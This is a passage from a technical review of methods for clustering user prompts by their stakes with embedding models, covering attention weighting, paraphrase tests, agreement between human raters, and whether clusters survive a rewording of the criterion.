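The bee sting prompts differ in only one of their 16 words, which changes the stakes. In a plain average, that word makes up a sixteenth of the embedding. If the language model gave it half of the attention, it would make up half of the embedding, eight times as much. This is a simplification, because the representations of the other words also reflect the one that differs. The two prompts would then be much easier to separate, but the two prompts in a neutral swap might be too. A larger share for "tongue" would also do little to bring the prompt containing it closer to the one about weak kidneys.

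The weights of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, improved all five embedding models in the main comparison. On news articles clustered by topic and by country, the combined score rose from 54–57 to 65–69. An instruction-trained version of Qwen3-Embedding scored 68. On the IntentEmotion triplets, scores rose by 25 to 58 points from 100, the score of an embedding that ignores the question. Nearly every other combination of six language models and ten embedding models also improved.

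The researchers tested whether the improvement came from which words were given weight. They shuffled the weights within each text, used the weights from another text, or kept only the average pattern of attention by position. None of these kept more than about a third of the improvement. Deleting the 10% of words with the most attention removed most of the improvement, while deleting a random 10% removed at most a quarter. These controls serve a similar purpose to an irrelevant criterion, since they change the embedding by about as much but ignore the question.

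The most important result for stakes is that Attention Relay raised the match between the clusters and the articles' countries by 15 to 27 points out of 100, while changing a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting location by less than a point. The classifier could already predict location from the original embeddings, although the clusters didn't follow it. So the method added hardly any information about location, but gave the existing information more influence on the clusters.

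This is possible because a classifier learns from labels, so it can rely on one small but consistent difference and ignore everything else. K-means has no labels and weights every difference by its size. A classifier could therefore identify the stakes perfectly in the invented general embedding from the start, even though k-means groups the prompts by subject.

*Don't Reinvent the Wheel* reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It uses a language model to summarise about 3,000 texts according to the instruction, then clusters the summaries and labels the groups. The labels are used to train a simple linear map that rearranges the original embeddings. For one embedding model, the combined score on news articles rose from 56 to 76. The map receives only the original embeddings, so it must use information they already contain. On a dataset of hateful and harmless texts, the score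 dropped from 52 to 16 when the researchers clustered the original texts instead of the summaries, because ordinary embeddings didn't distinguish the two kinds well enough to form useful groups.

### Why stakes may be harder than location

Luo and Chatziafratis also divided the news articles into those that named the country or its people and those that only implied where the events took place. For four of the five embedding models, the improvement on location was two to six times larger for the first group. Their explanation is that the method can only select from what the embedding model has computed. If an embedding model doesn't connect a city with its country, extra weight on the city's name won't help. The same limit applies to questions about how two things in a text are related.

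People rarely state what is at stake for them. The user with the swollen tongue, for example, doesn't write "this may be a life-threatening allergic reaction". Many of these articles state the location outright, whereas working out the stakes usually requires combining a few details with outside knowledge. So stakes may well be a harder case than location, but this is an inference from the results on news articles, since Luo and Chatziafratis didn't test stakes.

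Qwen3-Embedding, the only one of the five embedding models built on a language model, was an exception. It improved about as much when the country was only implied as when it was stated. Perhaps its embeddings already link the city to the country. If so, newer embedding models might handle implied stakes better than older ones. Methods that embed a language model's answer to the criterion have a further advantage, because the answer can include "possible severe allergic reaction" even when the prompt doesn't.

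*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also selects from existing information. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one concept, such as mentions of dogs. The embedding records which features a text activates. To cluster by a criterion, the researchers keep only the features whose labels resemble it. This makes the criterion's role unusually easy to inspect, and an equally large set of unrelated features could serve as the irrelevant criterion.

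The embedding records only that a text contains a concept, so "weak kidneys" and "ibuprofen" may each activate a feature while no feature represents the danger of combining them. Jiang and colleagues also report that the company that supplied their autoencoder had removed "a significant portion of harmful features", which might include some that a stakes criterion needs.

If clusters don't respond to a stakes criterion, it makes sense to train a classifier to predict stakes from the embeddings before giving up, using pairs on some subjects for training and pairs on others for testing. If the classifier succeeds, the embeddings probably contain the information, and stronger steering may make the clusters reflect it. If it does no better than guessing, the developer probably needs a method that adds information, such as having a language model judge each prompt against the criterion.

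### Irrelevant instructions and random keystrokes

Researchers have used irrelevant instructions as controls, though not for clustering prompts by stakes. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested older models by putting 25 texts in front of their examples. Twenty were instructions for judging toxicity, sentiment, topic or logical relations, and five were lists of random words such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?" They also embedded the examples without any added text.

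Relevant instructions didn't reliably produce better embeddings, and random words sometimes helped. One of their measures scores how well the labels fit groupings of the embeddings at every level of detail. With one version of the BERT model and film reviews labelled by sentiment, it gave these results:

| Text in front of the review | Score |
|---|---|
| Sentiment instruction | 88.56 |
| Topic instruction | 88.55 |
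| Random words | 88.48 |
| Nothing | 88.42 |

The relevant instruction ranked first, but the topic instruction did practically as well. Someone who saw only the top and bottom rows might miss this and report a small success. The models in this study (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) were not trained to follow instructions, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

The same problem persists in current models, at least for search. In *Your Prompt Should Do More* (October 2026), Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues tested eight embedding models with about 50 instructions each. The models had to find the answers to science questions and the translations of English sentences. The instructions ranged from "Retrieve the answer to the question" to instructions for unrelated tasks and random keystrokes like "asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm".

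Relevance alone did not determine how well the instructions for the science questions ranked. Seven of the 47 instructions were relevant, and between one and four of those ranked in the top seven, depending on the model. Random selection would put one there on average. Relevant instructions generally ranked higher for seven of the eight models, but many irrelevant ones did just as well. For one of the strongest models, a string of random keystrokes was among the best instructions.

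Myntti and colleagues found a likely reason when they measured how far each instruction moved a question's embedding. For most models, the instructions that moved it least tended to score best. An instruction could therefore do well in an ordinary test by changing very little. A stakes criterion could likewise appear to work because it leaves an already good grouping unchanged.

### A paraphrase in the pool

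Ordinary search tests contain few texts that would reveal whether a model ignores its instruction. Myntti and colleagues therefore added a paraphrase of every question to the pool of possible answers. A model that goes by general similarity should choose the paraphrase, and one that follows the instruction to find an answer should not.

On the science questions, results were poor even without paraphrases. With paraphrases, no model put the right answer first more than about 6% of the time under any instruction, and six of the eight stayed below 1%. On translation, two models still found the right translation about 95% of the time with their best instruction and language, but the other six fell to between 25% and 67%.

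A separate test used questions about Wikipedia passages. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right passage first for 72.4% of the questions, but for only 1.4% after the researchers added the paraphrases. Adding the same number of unrelated questions lowered the figure only to 68.5%, so the larger pool accounts for little of the drop. With the paraphrases added, the right passage still ranked in the top five for 77.8% of the questions.

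The 0.6-billion-parameter model almost never followed instructions in this test, which seems hard to reconcile with Luo and Chatziafratis's results. They found that the same model followed the question on 190 of 200 emotion and intent triplets, or 95% of the time.

Part of the explanation is probably which texts receive the instruction. In the triplets, the model embeds all three messages with the same instruction, which can bring out emotion in each. In the search test, only the query gets the instruction, and the passages and paraphrases have fixed embeddings. The instruction therefore has to move the query away from its own paraphrase and towards a passage that may be worded quite differently.

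The alternatives also differ. In a triplet, one candidate shares the anchor's emotion and the other shares its intent, so the two are fairly evenly matched. A paraphrase shares almost everything with the query, including its subject, tone and intent, whereas the right passage is related to the query only by answering it, which isn't a kind of similarity. Familiarity may also play a role, since emotion and intent are common labels in research datasets.

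In clustering, as in the triplets, every prompt gets the same criterion, so the high score is the more relevant of the two, though Myntti and colleagues didn't test clustering. But the contrast pairs also resemble the paraphrase test. The two bee sting prompts are nearly identical, so a method that groups by general similarity will keep them together whatever the criterion specifies. The prompts that should join the swollen-tongue prompt are about kidneys, homes and savings, and have far less in common with it. An embedding model that does well on emotion could still fail to group these prompts by stakes.

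Training can reduce the problem. Myntti and colleagues trained the small Qwen model further on questions and answers, using paraphrases as examples of wrong answers in half of the cases. When the pool included paraphrases, the share of questions for which the model ranked the right passage first rose from 1.4% to 47.0%. Without paraphrases in the pool, the share fell slightly, from 72.4% to 70.6%. The same training without paraphrases as wrong answers brought no such improvement. A developer could similarly train a model to treat the swollen-thumb prompt as a wrong match for the swollen-tongue prompt under a stakes criterion. The final test would then need pairs on subjects the training didn't cover, and the model should still group the thumb and tongue prompts together under the topic criterion.

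## Agreement with human judgments of the situation

A method can follow the stakes criterion and still group prompts differently than people would. For example, it might treat only physical danger as high stakes, and so group the user investing their life savings with the users who have little to lose. Checking for this requires situation labels, which are people's judgments of what kind of situation each prompt comes from, including its stakes.

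### Three kinds of agreement

Researchers can ask people whether they see the intended difference in each pair, how they would sort the whole set of prompts, or whether they would want the two users in a pair to get different answers. The results from these three questions won't always match.

It is easiest to check whether readers see the difference in stakes within a pair. Readers compare the two bee sting prompts and say which user has more to lose. If many of them choose the user with the swollen thumb or can't decide, the pair is faulty, and a clustering method shouldn't score lower for putting both prompts in the same cluster.

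Readers can agree that the stakes differ in all four pairs and still sort the full set of prompts differently. One reader might make two piles, for high and low stakes. Another might make three, for danger to health, possible loss of money or a home, and little to worry about. A clustering can match only one of these sortings exactly.

People may also want the same answer when their stakes differ. A cook and a parent measuring out medicine might both ask how many millilitres are in a teaspoon. The parent has more to lose, but "five" is the right answer for both. Conversely, the loan and the share in the friend's café both put £1,000 at stake, but the advice should differ. A developer who plans to choose one kind of reply for each cluster most needs the clusters to match people's judgments of which prompts should get the same kind of reply, and there is little evidence on whether they do.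 Kempermann and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing ratings of the same advice for different users, but their rater was a language model.

### Scoring clusters against people's groups

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two groupings by looking at pairs of prompts, so the clusters don't need names. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Calliope*, a paper on finding topics in private conversations, give the full formula. It needs four counts:

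- N = all possible pairs of prompts
- H = pairs that people put together
- C = pairs that the clustering puts together
- B = pairs that both put together

ARI = (B − HC/N) ÷ ((H + C)/2 − HC/N)

HC/N is the number of shared pairs we would expect if we shuffled the prompts but kept the group sizes the same. Subtracting it makes the score about 0 when the groupings agree only by chance. The score is 1 when the groupings are identical, because B, H and C are then equal.

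The eight prompts form 28 pairs. Suppose people split them into four high-stakes and four low-stakes prompts, which puts 12 pairs together. Grouping by subject puts 4 pairs together, none of which people put together, so

ARI = (0 − 12 × 4/28) ÷ ((12 + 4)/2 − 12 × 4/28) = −1.71 ÷ 6.29 = −0.27

| Clustering | C | B | ARI | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By stakes only | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| By stakes, with health apart from money and housing | 4 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
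| Every prompt alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two clusters, two subjects swapped | 12 | 4 | −0.17 | 0 |
| By subject | 4 | 0 | −0.27 | 0 |

Grouping by subject scores below zero because each cluster contains one high-stakes and one low-stakes prompt, which is a worse match to the human judgments than shuffling would usually give.

An ARI of 0.36 seems too low for the second clustering, which never mixes high and low stakes. V-measure suits this case better because its two parts, homogeneity and completeness, can be reported separately. Homogeneity is 1, but completeness is only 0.5 because each level of stakes is split across two clusters. The combined score is less useful because it is biased towards tiny clusters.

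ARI also falls quickly with small clustering errors. Moving one low-stakes prompt into the high-stakes cluster lowers it from 1 to 0.49. In a large set with two equal groups, ARI is roughly (2a − 1)², where a is the share of prompts in the correct cluster. It is therefore about 0.64 when 90% of the prompts are clustered correctly and 0.36 when 80% are.

A low score can also mean that the labels were wrong for the purpose. Cohen and colleagues give the example of film reviews labeled by sentiment. A good clustering by genre would match those labels badly.

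Cohen's kappa suits a different comparison, between two people who use the same named labels:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. If two people each call a random 5% of prompts high-stakes, they agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa is 0. Clusters have no names, so someone has to decide which ones count as high-stakes before using kappa to score them. For ratings on an ordered scale, weighted kappa penalizes small differences less than large ones.

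### How far people agree about stakes

The most direct evidence comes from the human ratings in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The study's main contributors rated the stakes of 20 items from each of its six outside datasets on a scale from 1 to 10, with two people rating each item. They then counted scores above 5 as high stakes and scores below 5 as low stakes.

On average, the two people agreed with each other on 77.6% of items, and a person agreed with GPT-4o's label on 86.7%. The two people agreed on 78% to 85% of items in five of the six datasets. In the sixth, Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts in which cultural background often matters, they agreed on only 58.3%, with a margin of error of 21 points. If both people call half of the items high-stakes, their agreement with each other corresponds to a kappa of about 0.55 overall and 0.17 on Aya.

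These are the easy cases, because the researchers had already removed the ambiguous items, which people would probably disagree about most. The raters had also worked on the same project, so they may have shared an idea of what "high-stakes" means. People from outside the project rating unfiltered prompts would probably agree less.

People may have agreed with GPT-4o more than with each other because they disagreed with its labels independently. On average, a person disagreed with GPT-4o's label on 13.3% of items. If two people did so independently, exactly one of them would disagree with the label on 2 × 0.133 × 0.867, or 23%, of items, and they would agree with each other on the other 77%. The observed agreement between people was almost exactly that. If the raters had shared a view of stakes that GPT-4o's labels didn't reflect, they would have disagreed with the same labels and agreed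 with each other more often. So most of the disagreement looks like scattered individual judgments, although the samples are small.

Disagreement of this kind limits the score that even an excellent clustering can reach. Suppose GPT-4o's labels are right and a clustering reproduces them perfectly. These are the approximate ARIs to expect in a large set with equal groups:

| Comparison | Prompts on the same side | ARI |
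|---|---|---|
| One person against another | 78% | 0.3 |
| Perfect clustering against one person | 87% | 0.54 |
| Perfect clustering against the majority of three people | 95% | 0.82 |

An ARI of 0.5 against one person's labels could therefore be close to the best achievable, while the same score against the majority label of many careful raters would mean the clustering had made real mistakes. The only way to distinguish these cases is to score people against each other on the same prompts. On Aya, one person's grouping would have an ARI of only about 0.03 against another's, so hardly any clustering result on those prompts would be informative.

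Adding raters helps only if their disagreements are independent mistakes. If half of the raters think that losing £1,000 is serious and half don't, a larger panel will stay divided, and the majority label will depend on who happened to take part.

### Rating similarity under a stated condition

Raters can also disagree because the question is unclear. C-STS, a conditional sentence similarity dataset, shows how much this matters. Its raters judge how similar two sentences are in one stated respect, much as they might compare two prompts under a criterion.

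In *C-STS*, Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023) paired captions of similar pictures. For each pair, workers wrote one condition under which the sentences are alike and one under which they differ, and other workers rated the similarity under each condition from 1 to 5. For example, captions about a windsurfer and a surfer get a 5 for "the base of the object", because both people stand on a board, but a 1 for "the way the object is propelled". The dataset has 18,908 items. On a sample of 100, three workers' ratings had a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.61, which the researchers call substantial agreement.

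The models of the time correlated poorly with the human ratings. The best one, which had been trained on the dataset, scored 47.5 on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, and GPT-4 scored 43.6.

A year later, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* that many of the human ratings were unreliable. Their annotators re-rated 150 items under the original guidelines and gave the same rating only 40% of the time. They then re-rated the whole validation set of 2,834 items under stricter rules. The new labels differed from the old ones for 55% of the items, and the researchers removed 214 items whose conditions didn't apply.

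They identified four causes, each of which could also affect labels for stakes:

| Cause | Example from C-STS | A similar problem with stakes |
|---|---|---|
| The scale doesn't suit the condition | Two sentences have the same number of people or they don't, but the scale has five steps | Rating "Is anyone in danger?" from 1 to 10 |
| The condition is vague | "The table" could mean its type, shape or size | "How serious is this?" could include other people or only the user |
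| Raters don't know how much to infer | A caption mentions a toilet and sink but doesn't call the room a bathroom | A user mentions a swollen tongue but not an allergic reaction |
| The text lacks the information | The condition is the animal's colour, but one caption doesn't give it | A question about losing weight says nothing about the user |

The stricter rules dealt with each cause. Annotators could use only 1, 3 or 5 for yes-or-no conditions, took a bare noun such as "the table" to mean its type, made only direct and confident inferences, and marked invalid items instead of guessing. Raters of stakes need similar rules, especially for inference. Someone who knows that a swollen tongue can be dangerous will rate a prompt about one very differently from someone who doesn't, even if both read it carefully.

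The 55% includes small changes, such as from 4 to 5, and changes that the new rules made unavoidable, so not all of it is error. But the old and new ratings had a correlation of only 49, so the differences weren't all small. The best model matched the original ratings about as well as the new human ratings did, although the two figures come from different parts of the dataset. Errors in the original labels therefore probably explain some of the models' poor results.

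This was hard to see from the kappa of 0.61. The workers came from one pool and had all passed the same qualification test, so they may have agreed partly because of shared habits that other people wouldn't learn from the written guidelines. A test of stakes should therefore include a second, separately recruited group with the same instructions, to check whether its labels match the first group's.

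*Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) used language models to correct the dataset's conditions and ratings, and training on the corrected data improved a model's correlation by 5.4%. Such corrections are useful for training data but risky for a test, because a similar model may have produced the clusters being tested.

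### Whether ratings follow the difference in a pair

Even with clear instructions, people's ratings may not follow the difference between two prompts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the human ratings used to train AI systems don't reflect genuine preferences. One of their studies resembles a test with contrast and paraphrase pairs, and uses an existing dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found seven pairs of very similar prompts that the same people had rated. They judged that three pairs made equivalent requests in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful.

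This table shows how people rated those four pairs. "Followed" means someone rated the more harmful prompt at least 16 points higher, and "reversed" means they rated it at least 16 points lower.

| What differs | Average, less harmful prompt | Average, more harmful prompt | Followed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request about gaining children's trust online concerns ages 14–16 or under 12 | 79.5 | 85.9 | 17.2% | 3.0% |
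| How many details about pupils a request covers | 28.4 | 51.1 | 49.5% | 7.4% |
| How graphic a story about animal cruelty should be | 68.2 | 74.2 | 21.0% | 10.0% |
| Whether a question about self-injury mentions avoiding the risks | 63.1 | 68.4 | 21.4% | 11.2% |

The first pair comes closest to testing stakes, because the younger children are more vulnerable. About 80% of people rated its two prompts within 15 points of each other. They may still have considered the children's age, since both prompts are alarming and someone who rates one of them 90 can't rate the other 16 points higher. Among people who clearly separated the two, nearly six times as many did so in the expected direction as in the opposite one.

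The equivalent pairs show how much of this could be noise. On those pairs, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points, compared with 20.2% on the vulnerability pair, which is about children's ages. If we treated these people as a clustering method and counted a gap of that size as a split, their corrected separation would be −9 points on the vulnerability pair and about 6 points over all four pairs. A method with a corrected rate this low would look like a failure, yet the direction of the ratings shows that people did respond to the differences. Clusters don't preserve that direction, which is another reason to collect ratings on an ordered scale before grouping them.

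These results depend on one researcher's judgment of which pairs were equivalent and which prompt was worse. In one of the "equivalent" pairs, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, the average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. Either the wording affected the ratings more than the children's ages did, or many raters saw a real difference that the researcher didn't.

Showing people both prompts in a pair side by side tests whether they can see the difference in stakes, but it also draws their attention to it. Showing the prompts separately, mixed in with others, tests whether the difference affects their judgment when nobody points it out. Separate presentation is closer to clustering, because the method processes each prompt without any information about which prompt it is paired with.

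Repeating some prompts later in the session helps to measure noise. In another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, though they chose this extreme case from ratings they already knew to be inconsistent. Repeats don't show whether raters interpret "stakes" differently. If one takes it to mean money and another takes it to mean physical danger, both can be consistent and still disagree. Asking for a one-line reason with some of the ratings would reveal such differences.

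### Grouping situations by people's reactions

Researchers can collect people's reactions to each situation and group the situations that get similar reactions, instead of asking people to label stakes. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues did this in *Morality is Contextual* (2025), using 300 short scenarios about six actions, including stealing, euthanasia and lying to support someone. Each action appears in 50 contexts, much as a contrast pair keeps the subject and changes the situation. The 101 participants each judged about 50 scenarios, choosing between blame, neutral and support, so every scenario got roughly 17 judgments.

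The method goes through the scenarios for one action and compares each scenario's judgments with the average judgments in every existing group. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

divergence = sum over the three responses of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the share of people who gave a given response to the new scenario, and q is that response's share in the group. If the smallest divergence is below 0.12, the scenario joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. Groups merge if they become nearly identical.

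In one example, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The responses were 59% support, 24% neutral and 18% blame. The closest group averaged 59%, 33% and 8%. The divergence was about 0.06, so the scenario joined that group.

Grouping scenarios by their full distribution of judgments preserves disagreement. If half of the participants blame an action and half support it, the average is the same as if everyone were neutral, but the distributions are very different, so the scenarios go into different groups. Developers may need a model to reply differently to a prompt that sharply divides people than to one that nobody cares about.

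With only 17 judgments per scenario, some groups will be due to chance. Even if a scenario's true distribution matched a group's exactly, its measured divergence would exceed 0.12 about one time in eight. The merging step undoes some of these accidental splits.

Morlat and colleagues predicted reactions to a scenario by having language models list features of its context, such as whether a patient had consented, and using those features to assign the scenario to a group. The predictions matched the majority judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the same models judged the scenarios directly. With three possible responses, random guessing would be right a third of the time. The grouping method had an advantage because it had learned from these participants' judgments, while the models answering directly had not. Two of the three models were also small, so the 30% result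 is weak evidence of how well the best models of 2026 would do.

In a test of stakes, readers could choose the best reply to each prompt from a plain answer, an answer with a warning, and advice to get help now. Prompts with similar distributions of choices would form the human groups, and ARI would measure how closely these groups match the clusters. This directly measures whether people want different answers, without requiring anyone to define stakes. However, readers can make similar choices for different reasons. They might want a warning because the danger is serious or because the question contains a misunderstanding. Collecting 17 judgments per prompt would also be manageable for a test set of 200 prompts, which would need 3,400 judgments, but not for a million real conversations.

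### Finding the odd one out

An odd-one-out test checks whether a reader can see what the members of a cluster have in common. In *Calliope*, a judge sees a list of six conversation summaries, five from one cluster and one from another, and tries to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Cohen and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as the judge, and note that people could judge instead.

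The judge was told to consider the "core intent and topic" of each summary, which favours clusters based on subject. For this to be a test of stakes, the instructions would have to mention stakes, or at least not mention topic. The judge should also see whole prompts, because the summaries in *Calliope* concentrate on what the user wants done. A summary of the weak-kidneys prompt might include only that the user wants to know how much ibuprofen to take.

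Finally, the prompts' subjects have to be balanced. A good set from the eight prompts would be weak kidneys, the landlord's notice, life savings and the swollen thumb. Each has a different subject, so people can't pick the odd one out by subject, and the thumb is the only low-stakes prompt. Asking "Which of these is different?" shows whether people notice stakes without a hint. Asking "Which user has the least to lose?" shows whether they can recognise stakes when asked to look for them.

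Using the same model to build the clusters and to judge them is risky. Cohen and colleagues were concerned about this in another test, where judges chose which of two clusterings they preferred, and they added other language models and human raters to that test. They considered the odd-one-out test more objective because it has a right answer, but the clusters determine that answer. If a model groups prompts by some quirk of wording, the same model may detect the quirk again and get a high score, while a person would see six unrelated messages.

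Larger clusters can also make the intruder harder to find, because their members usually vary more. Cohen and colleagues therefore plotted their scores against average cluster size. Two methods' scores are comparable only if their clusters are about the same size.

### Whose labels should count

Some raters disagree because they know different things. McKenzie and colleagues mention a request for "a funny story about sati", the historical practice in which a widow burned to death on her husband's funeral pyre. A rater who has never heard of sati may see a harmless request for a joke, and three such raters would outvote one who knows what it means.

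When the people affected and outside raters disagree about stakes, it helps to identify which part of the judgment they disagree about. Outside experts often know more about how likely harm is. The user who jokes about seeing double after a head injury doesn't think of it as an emergency and would probably label the stakes "low", so a doctor's label should count for more there.

The people affected often know more than outside raters about how bad an outcome would be. An outside rater may see the loss of £1,000 as a setback, while someone who has lived without savings knows that it can mean losing a home. People who have recovered from an eating disorder may recognise the danger in a question about dieting that looks ordinary to everyone else. So it seems reasonable to have experts judge the likelihood of harm and people who have been in similar situations judge its severity. If the groups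 still disagree, researchers can keep both sets of labels and report how well the clusters match each. A majority vote would usually discard the judgments of the smaller group, which will often be the people affected.

Removing unreliable raters can also change the majority verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues found that more consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has shown that the remaining labels are better, so a test of stakes should report its results with and without the removed raters.

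People who agree about the stakes of a prompt may still want different replies. Outside raters might want every answer about ibuprofen and weak kidneys to open with a long warning. People who have had kidney disease for years may agree that the stakes are high but want the answer first, because they have read the warning many times. If a model's replies depend on the clusters, researchers need to ask these users what kind of reply they want, as well as how high the stakes are for them.

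## Whether clusters survive a rewording of the criterion

A developer who wants to cluster prompts by stakes can phrase the criterion in more than one equally good way. Rewording stability measures how much the clusters stay the same when the phrasing changes but the meaning doesn't. To measure it, someone first has to decide which phrasings mean the same thing.

### Which wordings are equivalent

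Four related-sounding criteria can require quite different clusters. Each of the first three columns below changes one detail in the prompt about a user with a steady job and good savings who may lend £1,000 to a friend's thriving café. The last column compares the two bee sting prompts. Each cell shows whether the change should move the prompt to a different cluster.

| Criterion | A share instead of a loan | The café is nearly bankrupt | The user has no job or other money | Swollen tongue instead of thumb |
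|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How much could go wrong for this user?" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "How serious are the consequences?" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "How vulnerable is this person?" | No | No | Yes | No |
| "What decision is this person making?" | Yes | No | No | No |

No two rows match, but "how much could go wrong" and "how serious are the consequences" come closest and should give mostly the same clusters on ordinary prompts. They differ when only the likelihood of harm changes, as with the failing café, and when the harm falls on someone else, as with the mother who takes warfarin. Switching between any other two of the four wordings changes the criterion. The clusters may still overlap, because vulnerable people often have more to lose, but identical clusters for vulnerability and for the decision would mean the method wasn't applying the criterion it was given.

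Changing one or two words can also change the criterion. An answer to "*What* could go wrong?" might be kidney damage or a lost home, while an answer to "*How much* could go wrong?" might be a lot or a little. With the eight test prompts, a method given the "what" wording could reasonably separate health from money and housing within each level of stakes. Given the "how much" wording, it could reasonably form just two clusters. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between those groupings is only 0.36, although the method followed both instructions.

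It therefore seems best for people to decide which wordings are equivalent before any clustering. For each candidate wording, readers could mark whether the two prompts belong together in each of a dozen pairs like those in the table. They would also do this under the original criterion twice, a week apart. A wording would count as equivalent if readers' answers under it match their original answers about as often as the two sets of original answers match each other. The final list should then stay fixed, so that an analyst who dislikes the clusters from one wording can't decide afterwards that it meant something else.

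### Comparing wordings with repeated runs

The test itself has four steps:

1. Write about ten rewordings and keep those that the readers accept.
2. Cluster the same prompts three times under each wording, with the same number of clusters but a new random start. If a language model answers the criterion for each prompt, it should produce new answers for every run.
3. Calculate the ARI between every two groupings. Ten wordings with three runs each give 30 groupings and 435 comparisons, of which 30 are between runs of one wording and 405 are between different wordings.
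4. Compare the average ARI between wordings with the average between runs of one wording.

The average ARI between wordings means little without the average between repeated runs of the same wording. Suppose two methods both average 0.50 between wordings. If the first method's repeated runs average 0.52, nearly all of the disagreement between wordings is noise that would appear without any rewording. If the second method's repeated runs average 0.95, the phrasing has a large effect.

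If there are two clusters of equal size and the errors in each run are independent, dividing the first average by the second estimates how well the wordings would agree without the noise. This gives 0.50/0.52, or about 0.96, for the first method and 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, for the second. With other cluster sizes, the division is only a rough guide. To check whether a gap is due to chance, the analyst can shuffle the wordings among the 30 groupings many times and count how often a gap as large appears. The 405 comparisons are not independent evidence, because each grouping appears in many of them.

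Repeated runs of real methods can produce quite different clusters. In *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, Miller and Alexander (2024) sorted 38,639 Twitter biographies into ten clusters 50 times, from different random starts. With embeddings from a small language model, the average agreement between runs was 0.79, measured by adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance as ARI does. If rewording a criterion gave an agreement of 0.77 with a method like this, the rewording would have lowered agreement by about 0.02 from the 0.79 baseline, rather than by 0.23 from a perfect 1.

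The agreement scores in that study formed about three peaks. Miller and Alexander suggest that the algorithm may settle on one of three solutions, depending on where it starts. Running each wording only once could then be badly misleading. Two wordings might seem to disagree only because their runs settled on different solutions.

Agreement can be lower still when a language model does the grouping. In *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a model sorted notes on how to improve the prompts of AI agents into groups. Five runs on the same notes agreed with an ARI of 0.52 for one benchmark and 0.41 for another. The model also chose how many groups to form, which may have lowered the agreement.

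This instability may not have mattered much for that study's purpose. When Chu and colleagues replaced the language model's grouping with clusters of embeddings, the agents' final scores fell by less than 0.6 points on four benchmarks and by 1.2 on the fifth. Different groupings of the notes evidently led to similar improvements. This is less reassuring when clusters are used to track stakes, because the cluster may determine whether a user is told to get help.

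A low ARI can also come from a few borderline prompts. Suppose a large set has equal numbers of prompts at each of seven levels of stakes. If one wording splits the set between levels 3 and 4 and another splits it between levels 4 and 5, only the prompts at level 4 change sides, but the ARI between the groupings is about 0.51. Movement among middling prompts is little cause for concern, but the same ARI would be far worse if it came from prompts at levels 6 and 7, so the analyst should check which prompts moved.

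### Two tests of reworded instructions

Peng and colleagues included a rewording test in their 2024 study of InBedder, the models that embed a text by answering a question about it. For each of several clustering tasks, GPT-4 wrote 30 instructions:

- Ten *correct* instructions paraphrased the original. For "What is the topic of news?", one of them asked for the article's key topic.
- Ten *implicit* instructions hinted at the task, for example "What's making the headlines in today's paper?"
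- Ten *incorrect* instructions asked for something else, such as whether the article contained any statistics.

The researchers clustered the texts under each instruction and scored the clusters against the known labels. They then subtracted the average score for incorrect instructions from the average for correct instructions and from the average for implicit ones. Both differences were larger for InBedder than for Instructor or a Llama 2 chat model. InBedder also scored higher with correct instructions.

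The gaps are useful because they show whether a method responds to a change of criterion. A method whose clusters didn't depend on the instruction would have gaps of about zero, however good the clusters were. But an average over ten correct instructions doesn't show whether the different wordings produced the same clusters. Suppose two wordings each put 80% of prompts on the right side of a two-way split. Their groupings are identical if they make the same mistakes, but agree on only 68% of prompts, an ARI of about 0.13, if their mistakes are independent. The scores against the labels would be the same in both cases.

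An implicit version of a stakes criterion might be "Which of these people would you worry about tonight?" It's a reasonable stress test, but it may not mean the same as the original, because a reader might worry more about someone who is lonely than about someone who is about to lose their savings. Implicit wordings should therefore have a separate score from equivalent ones.

Wang and colleagues tested something narrower with GoalEx, in which one language model proposes cluster descriptions and another checks them against each text. They rewrote the standard instructions around the goal but left the goal itself alone. So the study shows how sensitive the method is to the surrounding template, and doesn't show what happens when the criterion changes its phrasing. These are some of the scores for how well the clusters matched the known groups, out of 100:

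| Clustering task | Original | Reworded proposal instructions | Reworded checking instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles by topic | 71 | 72 | 63 |
| News articles by topic | 70 | 68 | 67 |
| News articles by location | 76 | 75 | 82 |
| Invented texts by language | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Invented texts by style | 31 | 28 | 29 |

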